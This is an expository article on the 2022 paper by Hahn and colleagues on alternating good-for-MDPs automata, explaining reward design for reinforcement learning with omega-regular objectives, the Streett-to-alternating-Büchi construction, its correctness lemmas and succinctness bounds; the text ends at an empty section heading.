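# Alternating good-for-MDPs automata: the ATVA 2022 paper by Ernst Moritz Hahn and co-authors

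## Training an agent on a goal written as an automaton

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Rewards written by hand often fail to capture what the designer wanted. Researchers in formal verification have therefore looked for ways to state the goal precisely, usually in a temporal logic or as a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences, and to compute the reward from that statement.

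*Alternating Good-for-MDPs Automata*, by Ernst Moritz Hahn, Mateo Perez, Sven Schewe, Fabio Somenzi, Ashutosh Trivedi and Dominik Wojtczak, concerns goals that combine many fairness requirements, which earlier methods could handle only with very large automata. Hahn and colleagues presented it at ATVA 2022, a symposium on automated verification held online in October. A preprint from May 2022 includes worked examples that the conference version omits.

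### The agent's world, the goal and the product

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent repeatedly picks an action a in the current state s, and the next state is drawn from a fixed probability distribution T(s, a). There are finitely many states and actions. Each state has labels, which are the facts that hold there, such as "the robot is in office 1". A run of the MDP never ends, so it produces an infinite sequence of labels. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent does not know T and learns how good each action is in each state without estimating T.

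An omega-regular objective is a requirement on an infinite sequence that a finite automaton can check. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must visit two offices infinitely often. The automaton for this requirement has three states, and it cycles from its starting state q0 through q1 and q2 and back to q0 as the robot makes its rounds. The robot meets the requirement exactly when the automaton returns to q0 infinitely often.

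The robot's location alone does not show which office is due next, so the learning algorithm works on the product of the MDP and the automaton. The two run side by side, and the automaton reads the labels of the states visited. A state of the product is a pair (s, q) of an MDP state and an automaton state, so the automaton serves as the agent's memory. The agent needs this memory because standard algorithms look for a positional strategy, one without randomness that depends only on the current state. On the product, such a strategy can still depend on the past of the MDP, to the extent that q records it.

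Most arguments about products rely on end-components. An end-component is a part of an MDP that the agent can stay in forever while visiting all of it again and again. Under any strategy, the run eventually stays in some end-component with probability 1. To meet an omega-regular objective, the agent therefore has to reach a good end-component and behave properly inside it.

What makes an end-component good depends on the automaton's acceptance condition. Write inf(ρ) for the set of states that a run ρ of the automaton visits infinitely often. Three conditions matter here:

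- **Büchi.** There is one set F of accepting states, and the automaton accepts ρ if inf(ρ) ∩ F ≠ ∅. The two-office round is a Büchi requirement. (One can also mark transitions as accepting instead of states.)
- **Rabin.** There are k pairs of a red set Rᵢ and a green set Gᵢ. The automaton accepts ρ if, for at least one pair, inf(ρ) ∩ Rᵢ = ∅ and inf(ρ) ∩ Gᵢ ≠ ∅. An everyday case is "sooner or later, settle in the east wing for good or in the west wing for good". For the first pair, the east wing is green and everywhere else is red.
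- **Streett.** There are again k pairs, and the automaton accepts ρ if, for every pair, inf(ρ) ∩ Rᵢ = ∅ or inf(ρ) ∩ Gᵢ ≠ ∅. An everyday case is "any office that keeps calling the robot must keep getting visits", with one pair per office, where a call is red and a visit is green.

The number k is the index of the condition. Deterministic Rabin and Streett automata can express every omega-regular objective. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some of these objectives, such as the requirement to settle in one wing. Nondeterministic Büchi automata, in which a state may have several successors for the same letter, can express them all.

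### What the reward has to do

Hahn and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the automaton, and perhaps on some tuning parameters of the learning algorithm, but not on the MDP, whose probabilities are unknown in advance. They also require the reward to be faithful, meaning that a strategy that maximises the expected reward must also maximise the probability of meeting the objective. An earlier paper by Hahn, Perez and colleagues, *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), pairs faithfulness with a practical requirement, effectiveness, which means that common algorithms should find the optimal strategy quickly.

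Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues made the first attempt to meet these demands in 2014, starting from a deterministic Rabin automaton. They defined a separate reward function for each pair, with a penalty for red transitions and a bonus for green ones. They claimed that if some strategy meets the objective with probability 1, then for some pair, and for penalties large enough relative to the bonus, every reward-maximising strategy does too.

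Hahn, Perez and colleagues described a counterexample in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a preprint that became a conference paper in 2019. It is a grid world of four cells. In each cell the agent can rest, which means staying where it is, or go, which takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1−p. The agent must avoid the cell diagonally opposite the start and must eventually stay forever in either of the two cells next to the start. The solution is trivial, because an agent that goes once and then rests wherever it lands succeeds with probability 1.

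The automaton for this goal has two Rabin pairs, one for each acceptable cell, and a reward built from one pair can be earned only in that pair's cell. Suppose the reward is for the cell in the starting row. The agent reaches it at once with probability p. Otherwise it lands in the other acceptable cell. It should rest there, but this reward gives it a reason to go again, which returns it to the start with probability 1−p and sends it into the forbidden cell with probability p. Its chance x of success satisfies x = p + (1−p)²x, so x = 1/(2−p). The same calculation for the other pair gives 1/(1+p). At p = ½ both values are 2/3, so the trained agent fails a third of the time whichever pair the designer picks, even though it could always succeed.

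The preprint contains a second counterexample, with no red transitions. The agent chooses between a safe action that guarantees the objective and a risky one that collects reward more often if it goes well. If the favourable outcome has probability above one half, the risky action has the higher long-run average reward. This happens because a Büchi condition requires only that accepting transitions occur infinitely often, whereas the average also depends on how frequently they occur. A simple bonus for accepting transitions is therefore also unfaithful for Büchi conditions, the simplest of the three.

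These examples defeat particular rewards. They leave open whether a cleverer reward on the same Rabin automaton could work. Hahn, Perez and colleagues settled this in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a companion paper at the same symposium. They consider what they call memoryless translations, in which the reward depends on the automaton's current transition and on some parameters, with no further memory, and in which the ranking of strategies by reward matches the ranking by probability of acceptance. The parameters may be tuned to the MDP. The theorem assumes that the automaton is deterministic and that the way of adding up rewards is convex, meaning that any random mixture of optimal positional strategies is itself optimal. Discounted sums and long-run averages both have this property. Under these assumptions, if a memoryless translation exists,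 then the sets of states that count as accepting when visited infinitely often must be closed under union, and so must the rejecting ones. (A union counts only if the automaton can in fact visit all of it forever.)

The proof takes an MDP in which the agent can produce any label sequence, and two accepting sets E₁ and E₂. One strategy settles in E₁ and another in E₂. Both meet the objective with certainty, so both must earn the maximum reward, and by convexity a random mixture of the two earns it as well. The mixture visits all of E₁ ∪ E₂ infinitely often, so if the reward is faithful, that union must be accepting.

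Rabin conditions can break this rule. An agent may be allowed to settle in either the east wing or the west wing, but not to move between them forever. The theorem shows only that some Rabin automata have no memoryless translation with a convex sum of rewards. Both closure properties hold for automata with a single pair, but not always for those with two, as in the grid world. The abstract's broader claim that any attempt to use Rabin automata directly is bound to fail makes sense for a method meant to cover all of them.

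The result also doesn't show that the underlying objectives are unlearnable, since a designer can give up one of the assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives (2024)*, where LTL stands for linear temporal logic, drops the ban on extra memory and proves that a reward with finite memory can turn every omega-regular objective into a long-run average while preserving optimality. The construction may use the MDP's states and labels but not its probabilities, so it assumes somewhat more knowledge of the environment than Hahn and colleagues allow. They change the automaton instead.

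### Good-for-MDPs automata

A Büchi automaton avoids the trouble with pairs because it has no red set, but it must be nondeterministic to express every objective. A nondeterministic automaton accepts a word if at least one of its runs on that word is accepting, and that run can be chosen with knowledge of the whole infinite word. In the product, however, the agent must make the automaton's choices as the run unfolds, knowing only the past.

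The semantic probability, PSem, is the highest probability with which a strategy in the MDP can produce a label sequence in the automaton's language. The syntactic probability, PSyn, is the highest probability with which a strategy in the product, choosing both the actions and the automaton's moves, can produce an accepting run. PSyn can never exceed PSem, because the automaton has accepting runs only on words in its language. In *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Hahn, Perez and colleagues call an automaton good-for-MDPs (GFM) if PSyn = PSem in every finite MDP. Every deterministic automaton qualifies, because it never has more than one possible move.

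*On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) gives a small automaton that is not good for MDPs. It accepts exactly two words: a forever, and a single a followed by b forever. On reading the first a, the automaton must move either to a state that expects only a from then on or to one that expects only b. Suppose an MDP with no real choices starts in a state labelled a, then moves to a state labelled a with probability 2/3 or one labelled b with probability 1/3, and stays there. Every run produces one of the two accepted words, so PSem = 1. In the product, however, the agent must choose the automaton's move before it knows which state the MDP will enter next. Its best choice is the state that expects only a, so PSyn = 2/3. A learning algorithm running on this product would therefore estimate that the objective fails a third of the time, even though every run satisfies it.

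The gap comes from the automaton, not the language. A deterministic automaton that waits for the second letter before branching accepts the same two words and has no such gap. The difference can be as large as 1. Hahn and colleagues' 2019 paper describes a Büchi automaton that accepts every word over a and b but must keep guessing the next letter. If fair coin flips choose the letters, the probability that every guess is correct is 0, so PSem = 1 and PSyn = 0.

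A stricter property, good-for-games, requires that the automaton's choices can be resolved step by step even against an opponent. MDPs are more lenient because their random outcomes are not chosen to exploit a bad guess. Schewe and colleagues add that once a run has entered an end-component, the same states and choices keep recurring, so the automaton has effectively unlimited chances to choose correctly. The GFM definition quantifies over all finite MDPs, which makes it hard to check by inspection. Schewe and colleagues also prove that deciding whether an automaton is GFM is possible in exponential time and is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient general test is unlikely. In practice, researchers provide constructions that are proven to produce GFM automata.

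### Paying by the toss of a coin

To satisfy a goal written as a GFM Büchi automaton, the agent has to learn to take accepting transitions infinitely often. The reward in the 2018 preprint by Hahn and colleagues turns this into a problem of reaching a target. The construction adds a new state t to the product and redirects every accepting transition so that it leads to t with probability 1−ζ, for a fixed ζ between 0 and 1, and otherwise continues as before. Reaching t earns a reward of 1 and ends the training episode. An implementation doesn't have to build this modified product. It can run the automaton on the labels it observes and toss a biased coin at each accepting transition.

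After n accepting transitions, the agent has received the reward with probability 1−ζⁿ. With ζ = 0.99, that is about 63% after 100 transitions and 99.3% after 500. An agent that keeps taking accepting transitions forever is therefore certain to receive the reward eventually. An agent that takes a few and then gets stuck will probably not receive it, and the chance that it does is the only source of error.

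How large that error can be follows from a simple bound. For a positional strategy σ, let a(σ) be the probability that its run in the product is accepting, and p(σ) the probability that it gets paid. Let f(σ) be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its final end-component. Then

a(σ) ≤ p(σ) ≤ a(σ) + (1−ζ)·f(σ).

The left inequality holds because accepting runs reach t with probability 1. The right one holds because a failing run can reach t only during the early stretch, where each accepting transition leads to t with probability 1−ζ. Since there are only finitely many positional strategies, there is a positive gap δ between the best value of a(σ) and the next best. Let f_max be the largest value of f over all positional strategies and starting states. If a threshold ζ′ satisfies (1−ζ′)·f_max < δ, then for every ζ above ζ′, a suboptimal strategy is less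 likely to reach t than an optimal one. This gives the limit reachability theorem, which states that for all ζ > ζ′, any strategy that maximises the probability of reaching t is optimal in the product and, because the automaton is GFM, yields an optimal strategy for the original MDP.

Suppose that f_max = 10 and δ = 0.05. Then any ζ above 0.995 is safe. But both numbers depend on the unknown MDP, so the user has to guess a safe ζ even though the reward rule is the same for every environment. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* makes this complaint about every earlier method its authors knew of. No guess is needed if some strategy meets the objective with probability 1. Any ζ then works, because only such strategies are certain to be rewarded.

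Even then, numerical learning can go wrong when ζ is small. The 2018 preprint reports a test on an MDP with two routes, one lined with accepting transitions but leading nowhere useful, the other with none until it reaches a good end-component. Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, was run for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. For small ζ it assigned the two routes equal value, and the resulting strategy, which picked between them at random, succeeded half the time. As ζ approached 1, the success rate jumped from 0.5 to 1. Raising ζ also increases the expected number of accepting transitions before a reward, which is 1/(1−ζ), and Hahn and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that rewards then come late and are sparse. Still, the method succeeded on both counterexamples described above, where the Rabin rewards had failed. The learned probability of success was 1 on each, and a model checker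 with full access to the MDP confirmed it.

### From Rabin to Büchi with a single guess

Hahn and colleagues describe a simple way to build a GFM Büchi automaton when the objective is given as a deterministic Rabin automaton with n states and k pairs. They make k+1 copies of the automaton, numbered 0 to k. The run starts in copy 0, which follows the original automaton and has no accepting states. The agent may jump to one of the copies 1 to k at any step, but only once. In copy i, the green states of pair i are accepting, and a red state of pair i leads to a dead end. Including the dead end, the result has n(k+1)+1 states, so a Rabin automaton with ten states and three pairs becomes a Büchi automaton with 41 states.

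By jumping, the agent claims that pair i will hold from then on. This claim has no deadline, unlike the guess in the example of Schewe and colleagues. The agent can stay in copy 0 until the product reaches an end-component where some pair can be satisfied, and jump then, when it no longer needs foresight. In the grid world, it goes once, sees which of the two acceptable cells it has landed in, and jumps to the copy for that cell. The impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because the new automaton is nondeterministic and the copy number provides the extra memory that a direct Rabin reward lacks.

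One jump is enough because a Rabin condition needs only one of its pairs to hold. In a Streett condition every pair must hold, so there is no single copy to jump to.

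## Turning a Streett automaton into an alternating good-for-MDPs automaton

Streett conditions arise when a goal combines several fairness requirements. The standard case is strong fairness. *Symbolic Algorithms for Graphs and Markov Decision Processes with Fairness Objectives* (2018) informally defines it as the requirement that any event that is possible infinitely often also happens infinitely often. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) describes the same condition in terms of requests and grants, which correspond to the red calls and green visits in the earlier office example.

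Specifications in GR(1) (generalised reactivity of rank 1) lead to Streett conditions as well. A GR(1) formula states that if certain assumptions hold infinitely often, then certain guarantees do too. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, check models of a drone against four such formulas. One requires the drone to reach its target infinitely often if it returns to its initial region infinitely often and is free of deadlock infinitely often. A deterministic automaton can express this with a single Streett pair. It passes a red state each time both assumptions have held since the last red state, and a green state each time the drone reaches the target. As Hahn and colleagues point out, a conjunction of GR(1) formulas can therefore be expressed naturally as a deterministic Streett automaton.

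They also mention minimising the probability of satisfying a Rabin objective. A run fails a Rabin condition exactly if, for every pair, inf(ρ) ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ or inf(ρ) ∩ Gᵢ = ∅. This is a Streett condition with the two colours swapped. A designer who wants the robot never to settle permanently in one wing therefore has a Streett objective.

### A robot that has to remember

An invented example shows why these objectives are hard for a learning algorithm. A robot stands at a hub, goes to room A or room B, and returns through a corridor. Room A is labelled a, room B is labelled b, and the hub and corridor are blank. The robot must visit both rooms infinitely often.

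The Streett automaton for this goal has three states, blank, a and b, which record the last label read. It starts in blank and has two pairs. Both have the red set {blank}, while the green set is {a} for pair 1 and {b} for pair 2. The robot keeps returning to the hub whatever it does, so the automaton visits blank infinitely often. Each pair therefore holds only if the robot visits that pair's room infinitely often.

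In the product, the automaton reads the label of the place that the robot is leaving. The robot always arrives at the hub from the corridor, so the automaton is in the state blank at every visit. The product state is therefore always the same at the hub, and a positional strategy picks the same room each time. It fails with certainty, although a robot that alternates between the rooms always succeeds.

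Tossing a coin at the hub would also succeed with probability 1. However, some positional strategy always maximizes a discounted or average reward, and every positional strategy fails here, so no such reward on this product is maximized only by strategies that succeed. Hahn and colleagues make this argument against Streett automata in their impossibility paper. The closure rule from that paper also fails here, because visiting only {blank, a} or only {blank, b} infinitely often is rejecting, but visiting their union infinitely often is accepting.

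One remedy is to build the missing memory into a nondeterministic automaton, but this can make the automaton exponentially larger. Hahn and colleagues instead add an opponent who repeatedly demands the visits the robot still has to make.

### Automata with an opponent

In a nondeterministic good-for-MDPs automaton, the agent makes all the choices. Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) call these choices angelic in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*. An alternating automaton also has choices that work against the agent. Its states are either nondeterministic, where an acceptance player picks the successor, or universal, where a rejection player picks it.

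The automaton accepts a word if the acceptance player can make the run accepting no matter what the rejection player does. Equivalently, it accepts the word if there is a tree of runs that keeps one successor at each nondeterministic state and all successors at each universal state, and every run in the tree is accepting.

The product of an MDP and an alternating automaton is a game. The acceptance player picks the MDP's actions and the successors of nondeterministic automaton states. The rejection player picks the successors of universal states, after seeing which action the acceptance player has taken. Chance decides the next MDP state as before. The syntactic probability becomes the value of this game:

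PSyn = sup_σ inf_π Pr(the run takes accepting transitions infinitely often),

where σ ranges over the strategies of the acceptance player and π over those of the rejection player. Hahn and colleagues call an alternating automaton good-for-MDPs if PSyn = PSem in every finite MDP. PSem keeps its old meaning. Without universal states, the rejection player has nothing to decide and the definition reduces to the earlier one. Both players have optimal positional strategies in such Büchi games.

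### Declaring and challenging

If the agent stays in an end-component and visits all its states infinitely often, the Streett condition holds exactly when every pair with a red state in the component also has a green state there. In the construction, the acceptance player therefore announces when the run has reached such a component, and the rejection player may then try to name a pair that fails.

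Let the deterministic Streett automaton S have states Q, initial state q₀, transition function δ and pairs (Gᵢ, Rᵢ) for i = 1, …, k. Hahn and colleagues assume that Gᵢ and Rᵢ are disjoint. This loses nothing, because a state with both colours satisfies its pair whenever it recurs, so one can remove it from the red set. The alternating Büchi automaton A works as follows, where q′ = δ(q, x) is the state that S enters from q on the letter x:

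- The nondeterministic states are those of Q, called the original copy, and the run starts there in q₀. The universal states are the pairs (q, i) with i = 0, …, k, so there are k+1 further copies of Q.
- From q in the original copy, the acceptance player moves either to q′ or to (q′, 0). The move to the 0-copy is the declaration, and it is final.
- From (q, i), the rejection player moves to (q′, j). Let I(q′) contain 0 and every j for which q′ is in Rⱼ. If q′ is in Gᵢ, she picks j from I(q′) ∖ {i}. Otherwise she picks j from I(q′) ∪ {i}. The set G₀ is empty.
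- A transition from (q, i) to (q′, j) is accepting if i ≠ j or if i = j = 0. No other transition is accepting.

The rejection player moves to the i-copy to challenge the acceptance player to reach a green state of pair i. She can do this only at a red state of that pair. She can then stay in the i-copy until the automaton enters a green state of the pair, when she must leave. The acceptance player wins if the rejection player changes copy infinitely often or if the run spends infinitely many steps in the 0-copy. He loses if he never declares, or if she eventually stays in one i-copy forever.

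The definition also lets her withdraw a challenge at any time by returning to the 0-copy. This never helps her when she has another move, so an implementation can leave it out.

In the hub example, A has 3 × 4 = 12 states. The table lists the copies the rejection player can choose from, depending on the current copy and the state S enters next.

| Current copy | S enters blank | S enters a | S enters b |
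|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no challenge) | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (visit room A) | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 2 (visit room B) | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2 | 0 |

Every move in the table is accepting except staying in copy 1 or staying in copy 2. The robot can declare on its first step, since it can cover the whole building forever. After that, whenever it is at the hub, it goes to room A if it is in copy 1, to room B if it is in copy 2, and to either room if it is in copy 0.

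Suppose the robot is at the hub in copy 2 and sets off for room B. If the rejection player keeps her challenge, S enters b after the visit, and she has to return to copy 0 by an accepting transition. She can avoid this by switching to copy 1 as the robot leaves the hub, because she moves after it has chosen its room. But the switch is also an accepting transition, and if she keeps the new challenge, the robot meets it on its next trip. Every round trip contains at least one accepting transition, so the robot wins with certainty and PSyn = PSem = 1. Its strategy is positional, since the game has a separate hub state for each copy.

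A robot that always chooses room A loses this game. The rejection player moves to copy 2 and stays there, because S never enters b.

She can do so only because the "∪ {i}" in the definition keeps a challenge active at states that are neither red nor green for its pair. The preprint, *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022), omits this term, but the conference version includes it. Under the preprint's definition, a challenge for room B would lapse through an accepting transition when S enters a. The robot could then win by always choosing room A. If room B were locked, PSyn would be 1 and PSem would be 0. The problem doesn't arise in the preprint's worked example, because each of the two states in its Streett automaton is red for one pair and green for the other, so a challenge never reaches a neutral state.

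### The game is worth at least the true optimum

In Lemma 1, Hahn and colleagues state that, for every MDP M, the acceptance player can win in M × A with a probability at least as high as the best achievable in M × S. Since S is deterministic, the best probability achievable in M × S is the true optimum for the objective.

The proof starts with an optimal strategy σ for M × S, which may need memory, but only a finite amount, and needs no randomness. Fixing σ turns the product into a finite Markov chain whose states include the memory of σ. With probability 1, the run enters a leaf component, a set of states that it never leaves, and visits every state in it infinitely often. The Streett condition therefore holds with probability 1 or 0 in each leaf component. The success probability of σ is the probability of reaching an accepting leaf component.

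In M × A, the acceptance player follows σ in the original copy and declares when the run enters an accepting leaf component. He keeps following σ afterwards and ignores the copy number. The rejection player can challenge him on pair i only if the component contains a red state of that pair. Because the component is accepting, it also contains a green state of pair i in that case, and the run visits that state infinitely often with probability 1. The rejection player cannot prevent these visits, since neither σ nor the probabilities in the MDP depend on the copy number.

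If she keeps a challenge, the run therefore reaches a green state with probability 1, and she has to leave the copy by an accepting transition. Changing or withdrawing the challenge is also an accepting move, and every step in the 0-copy is accepting. The acceptance player thus wins with probability 1 from every accepting leaf component. He therefore wins with at least the success probability of σ, which proves the lemma.

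At the hub, σ could alternate between the rooms regardless of the challenges. It would still meet, within two trips, each challenge that the rejection player keeps.

### Why the converse also needs a proof

The inequality of Lemma 1 would be enough for a nondeterministic automaton, since its PSyn can never exceed its PSem. For an alternating automaton, PSyn may exceed PSem, because the acceptance player sees each challenge and can adapt the MDP's actions to it, while a real controller sees no challenges.

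Some alternating automata overstate the chance of success for this reason. In one example, the rejection player names room A or room B on the first letter, and the automaton then accepts if the first room the robot visits is the named one. A word would have to satisfy both possible demands to be accepted, so the language is empty and PSem = 0. But if the robot starts in the corridor, the rejection player has already named a room by the time the robot has to choose one at the hub. The robot goes to the named room, so PSyn = 1.

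Hahn and colleagues' Lemma 2 rules out such a gap for A by converting a strategy for the game into a controller with its own memory. Together, the two lemmas show that M × A and M × S have the same value for every MDP M. The proof also needs A and S to have the same language, because PSem for A refers to the language of A. An MDP without choices or randomness produces a single, eventually periodic word, so applying the lemmas to such MDPs shows that A and S accept the same eventually periodic words. Omega-regular languages that agree on all eventually periodic words are identical, so A recognises the language of S and is good-for-MDPs.

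### Why the automaton is not good-for-games

The acceptance player has to know when it is safe to declare. In an MDP, he can wait until the run enters a suitable end-component, but an opponent who controls the environment can keep him waiting forever.

Boker and Lehtinen (2019), in *Good for Games Automata*, call an alternating automaton good for games if, in every game where one player wants to produce a word in the automaton's language, that player can win the game exactly when the same player can win its product with the automaton. They prove that it is enough to check finite games in which only one of the two players moves.

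The preprint by Hahn and colleagues contains a game of this kind on which A fails. The Streett automaton has two states, a and b, which record the last letter read. Its only pair has the red set {a} and an empty green set, so the automaton accepts the words with finitely many a's. The rejection player makes every move in the game. In the initial state she can produce b and stay, or produce a and move to a second state, where she produces b forever. Every play contains at most one a, so the acceptance player wins every play.

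In the product with A, however, she can produce b until he declares and then produce a. The automaton enters its red state and she moves to the 1-copy. Pair 1 has no green state, so she can keep this challenge forever. He also loses if he never declares, because the original copy has no accepting transitions. This counterexample works only if the challenge remains in place during the b's that follow, which requires the conference version's definition. The preprint's omission of "∪ {i}" therefore looks like a slip.

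The difficulty disappears if her decision is replaced by a random choice. Suppose each step in the initial state produces *a* with probability 0.1. The run then eventually moves to the second state with probability 1, so the acceptance player can wait for this before he declares.

Bahmani and colleagues show when this difference begins to matter for nondeterministic automata. They study interval MDPs, in which an adversary chooses each transition probability from a given interval. If every transition that can occur has a lower bound above 0, good-for-MDPs automata suffice. If an interval includes 0 and some positive values, the adversary can switch the transition off, and correctness in general requires a good-for-games automaton. In the preprint's game, if the probability of a must lie between 0.1 and 0.5, the acceptance player can still wait for the a. If it may lie anywhere between 0 and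 0.5, the adversary can hold it at 0 until the acceptance player declares and then raise it.

No alternating Büchi automaton for "finitely many a's" is good-for-games, because no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises this language. Boker and Lehtinen prove that alternating good-for-games automata are only as expressive as deterministic automata with the same acceptance condition and index. In a good-for-games automaton, each player can make all choices using a finite-memory strategy that depends only on the past. Running both strategies alongside the automaton removes every choice and leaves a deterministic automaton with the same type of acceptance condition. Alternating good-for-MDPs Büchi automata, however, can recognise every omega-regular language, because each such language has a deterministic Streett automaton to which Hahn and colleagues' construction applies.

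## How much smaller the alternating automaton is

Hahn and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that an alternating GFM Büchi automaton can be exponentially smaller than every equivalent nondeterministic Büchi or Rabin automaton. One of the argument's two premises is their own construction, which turns a deterministic Streett automaton with n states and k pairs into a GFM automaton for the same language. The resulting automaton has n(k+2) states, with n in the original copy and n(k+1) in the others.

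The other premise is a pair of lower bounds from a 1989 paper by Shmuel Safra and Moshe Vardi. In the worst case, a nondeterministic Büchi automaton equivalent to such a Streett automaton needs n·2^Θ(k) states, and an equivalent nondeterministic Rabin automaton needs 2^Θ(n). These bounds hold whether or not the nondeterministic automaton is GFM.

Θ(k) means k up to constant factors. If the factor were 1, the Büchi automaton would be 4, 32 and 1,024 times as large as the Streett automaton for k = 2, 5 and 10. For the same values of k, the alternating automaton is 4, 7 and 12 times as large as the Streett automaton. A factor of ½ would reduce the 1,024 to 32, so the bound describes how the size grows with k, not the size of a particular automaton.

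### Why a conjunction is expensive

Suppose there are k offices, and take the earlier requirement that any office that keeps calling the robot must keep getting visits. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can guess which offices will never call again. It rejects if one of them does call, and it waits for visits to the others in a fixed order, with an accepting transition after each full round. Its state must record the guess and the office that is due next. This takes k·2^(k−1) + 2 states, including one for the time before the guess and one for the case where all calls stop, but excluding a dead end. The automaton is GFM because the agent can delay the guess until the run has settled in an end-component. The exponential size therefore comes from the conjunction, not from the GFM requirement.

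No nondeterministic Büchi automaton for this goal has fewer than 2^k states. The letters are a call and a visit for each office, plus a blank. For each set X of offices, consider a word that forever repeats a long stretch of calls from all the offices in X, followed by one visit to each. (For the empty set, the word is all blanks.) The word meets the requirement, so the automaton has an accepting run on it. If the stretches are long enough, some state occurs twice in each of them, so some state p_X occurs twice in infinitely many stretches.

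Let Y be a set that lacks some office in X. Suppose the accepting run for Y also visited p_X infinitely often. We could then insert a loop of calls from X at each of these visits. The run would still be accepting, because visiting extra states cannot violate a Büchi condition, but the office missing from Y would keep calling and never get a visit. So the run for Y visits p_X only finitely often, and p_X differs from p_Y. At least one of any two different sets contains an office that the other lacks, so the automaton needs a separate state for each of the 2^k sets.

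The Streett automaton for this goal records only the last letter, so it has 2k+1 states, and the construction gives (2k+1)(k+2) states. Since the last letter has no effect on later moves, merging the states that differ only in that letter leaves k+2 states.

| Offices | Alternating, as constructed | Alternating, after merging | Smallest nondeterministic Büchi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 4 to 6 |
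| 5 | 77 | 7 | 32 to 82 |
| 10 | 252 | 12 | 1,024 to 5,122 |

The alternating automaton stays small because it stores only one challenge at a time. But the saving is a worst-case result. At the hub with rooms A and B, both rooms are always required, so there is nothing to guess. A Büchi automaton with three states can check the two rooms in turn, whereas the construction produced twelve states.

### The Rabin bound depends on what one counts

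The insertion argument does not work for Rabin automata, because the inserted loop may contain a red state. Boker (2017) proved in *Rabin vs. Streett Automata* that every Streett automaton with n states has an equivalent nondeterministic Rabin automaton with at most 2n² states. This contradicts the 2^Θ(n) state bound that Hahn and colleagues cite. According to Boker, the best lower bound known before his paper was linear, and the exponential figure was only an upper bound.

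Boker's construction starts from the sets of states that an accepting run may visit infinitely often. For one such set E, the standard method uses a copy of the automaton for each state in E, and the run moves to the next copy only when it visits the current copy's state. There may be 2^n such sets, so giving each set its own copies can make the automaton exponentially larger. Instead, he has all the sets share 2n copies arranged in a circle. Every second copy is a "bridge", which the run must leave after one step.

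Each set E then gets its own Rabin pair. The green state lies in one of the bridges, so a run that visits it infinitely often must keep going round the circle. The red set contains every state outside E and, in the bridge for each state of E, everything except that state. A run that satisfies the pair therefore visits every state of E infinitely often and eventually visits no others.

This construction reduces the number of states by adding Rabin pairs. For ten offices, the Streett automaton has 21 states, so the Rabin automaton has at most 882, fewer than any equivalent Büchi automaton. But the Rabin automaton has 118,097 pairs, one for each accepting set. Having fewer states doesn't help a learning algorithm that needs a Büchi condition, because translating from Rabin to Büchi multiplies the number of states by roughly the number of pairs.

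Boker therefore also considers total size, which he defines as the largest of the numbers of letters, states, transitions and pairs. By this measure, translating Streett automata into Rabin automata does cause a 2^Θ(n) blow-up. His lower bound uses a family of Streett automata from Safra's doctoral thesis. Their size is proportional to n, but equivalent Büchi automata need on the order of 2^n states. A Rabin automaton with m states and p pairs has an equivalent Büchi automaton with about m·p states, so m·p must be at least on the order of 2^n. The larger of m and p, and therefore the Rabin automaton's total size, is then at least on the order of 2^(n/2).

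The theorem therefore needs two measures of size. Compared with nondeterministic Büchi automata, the alternating automaton can have exponentially fewer states. Compared with nondeterministic Rabin automata, the argument shows an exponential saving only in total size. This saving holds because the alternating automaton has a single Büchi condition, and its numbers of states and transitions are polynomial in the size of the Streett automaton. In the abstract and introduction, Hahn and colleagues correctly claim exponential succinctness only over nondeterministic Büchi automata. In the abstract, they also describe the translation from Streett automata to nondeterministic Rabin automata as exponential, which is true of total size but not of the number of states.

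### When there are many pairs

The alternating automaton is small compared with n only if k is moderate. Cai and Zhang note in *A Tight Lower Bound for Streett Complementation* (2011) that k can be exponential in n. For example, suppose a robot must keep visiting at least six of ten rooms, a goal adapted from an example of Boker's. A Streett automaton that records only the last letter needs 252 pairs, one for each set of five rooms, to ensure that the robot keeps visiting at least one room in each set.

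With 11 states and 252 pairs, the construction gives 2,794 states, or 254 after merging. A deterministic Büchi automaton that records the rooms visited until it has six different ones, then starts again, needs 638 states. The alternating automaton is therefore more than four times larger before merging.

### What is new about the saving

Researchers already knew that alternating Büchi automata can be exponentially smaller than nondeterministic ones. The standard way to remove alternation, which dates from 1984, follows all branches of a run at once. For each of the alternating automaton's n states, it records whether any branch is in that state and, if so, whether that branch still has to visit an accepting state. These three possibilities give a nondeterministic automaton with at most 3^n states. Boker, Kupferman and Rosenberg proved in *Alternation Removal in Büchi Automata* that this construction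 is close to optimal. For every n ≥ 4, they describe an automaton with n states, all universal, whose nondeterministic equivalents need at least 3^n/6 states.

A small alternating automaton for a Streett condition is also easy to find if it need not be GFM. The rejection player picks one pair at the start, and the acceptance player must then show that this pair holds, which takes about 2kn states. But this automaton can overstate the chance of success, like the earlier one in which the rejection player names a room on the first letter. If a robot must keep visiting two rooms but can only ever enter one of them, it can learn which room the rejection player picked and then enter that one.

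In Hahn and colleagues' construction, the rejection player can challenge the robot on the other room later. They show that the exponential saving is still possible when the automaton must be good for MDPs (GFM). The saving applies to the automaton used in learning, but the final controller may still need a memory of size k!.

### Gaps between related classes

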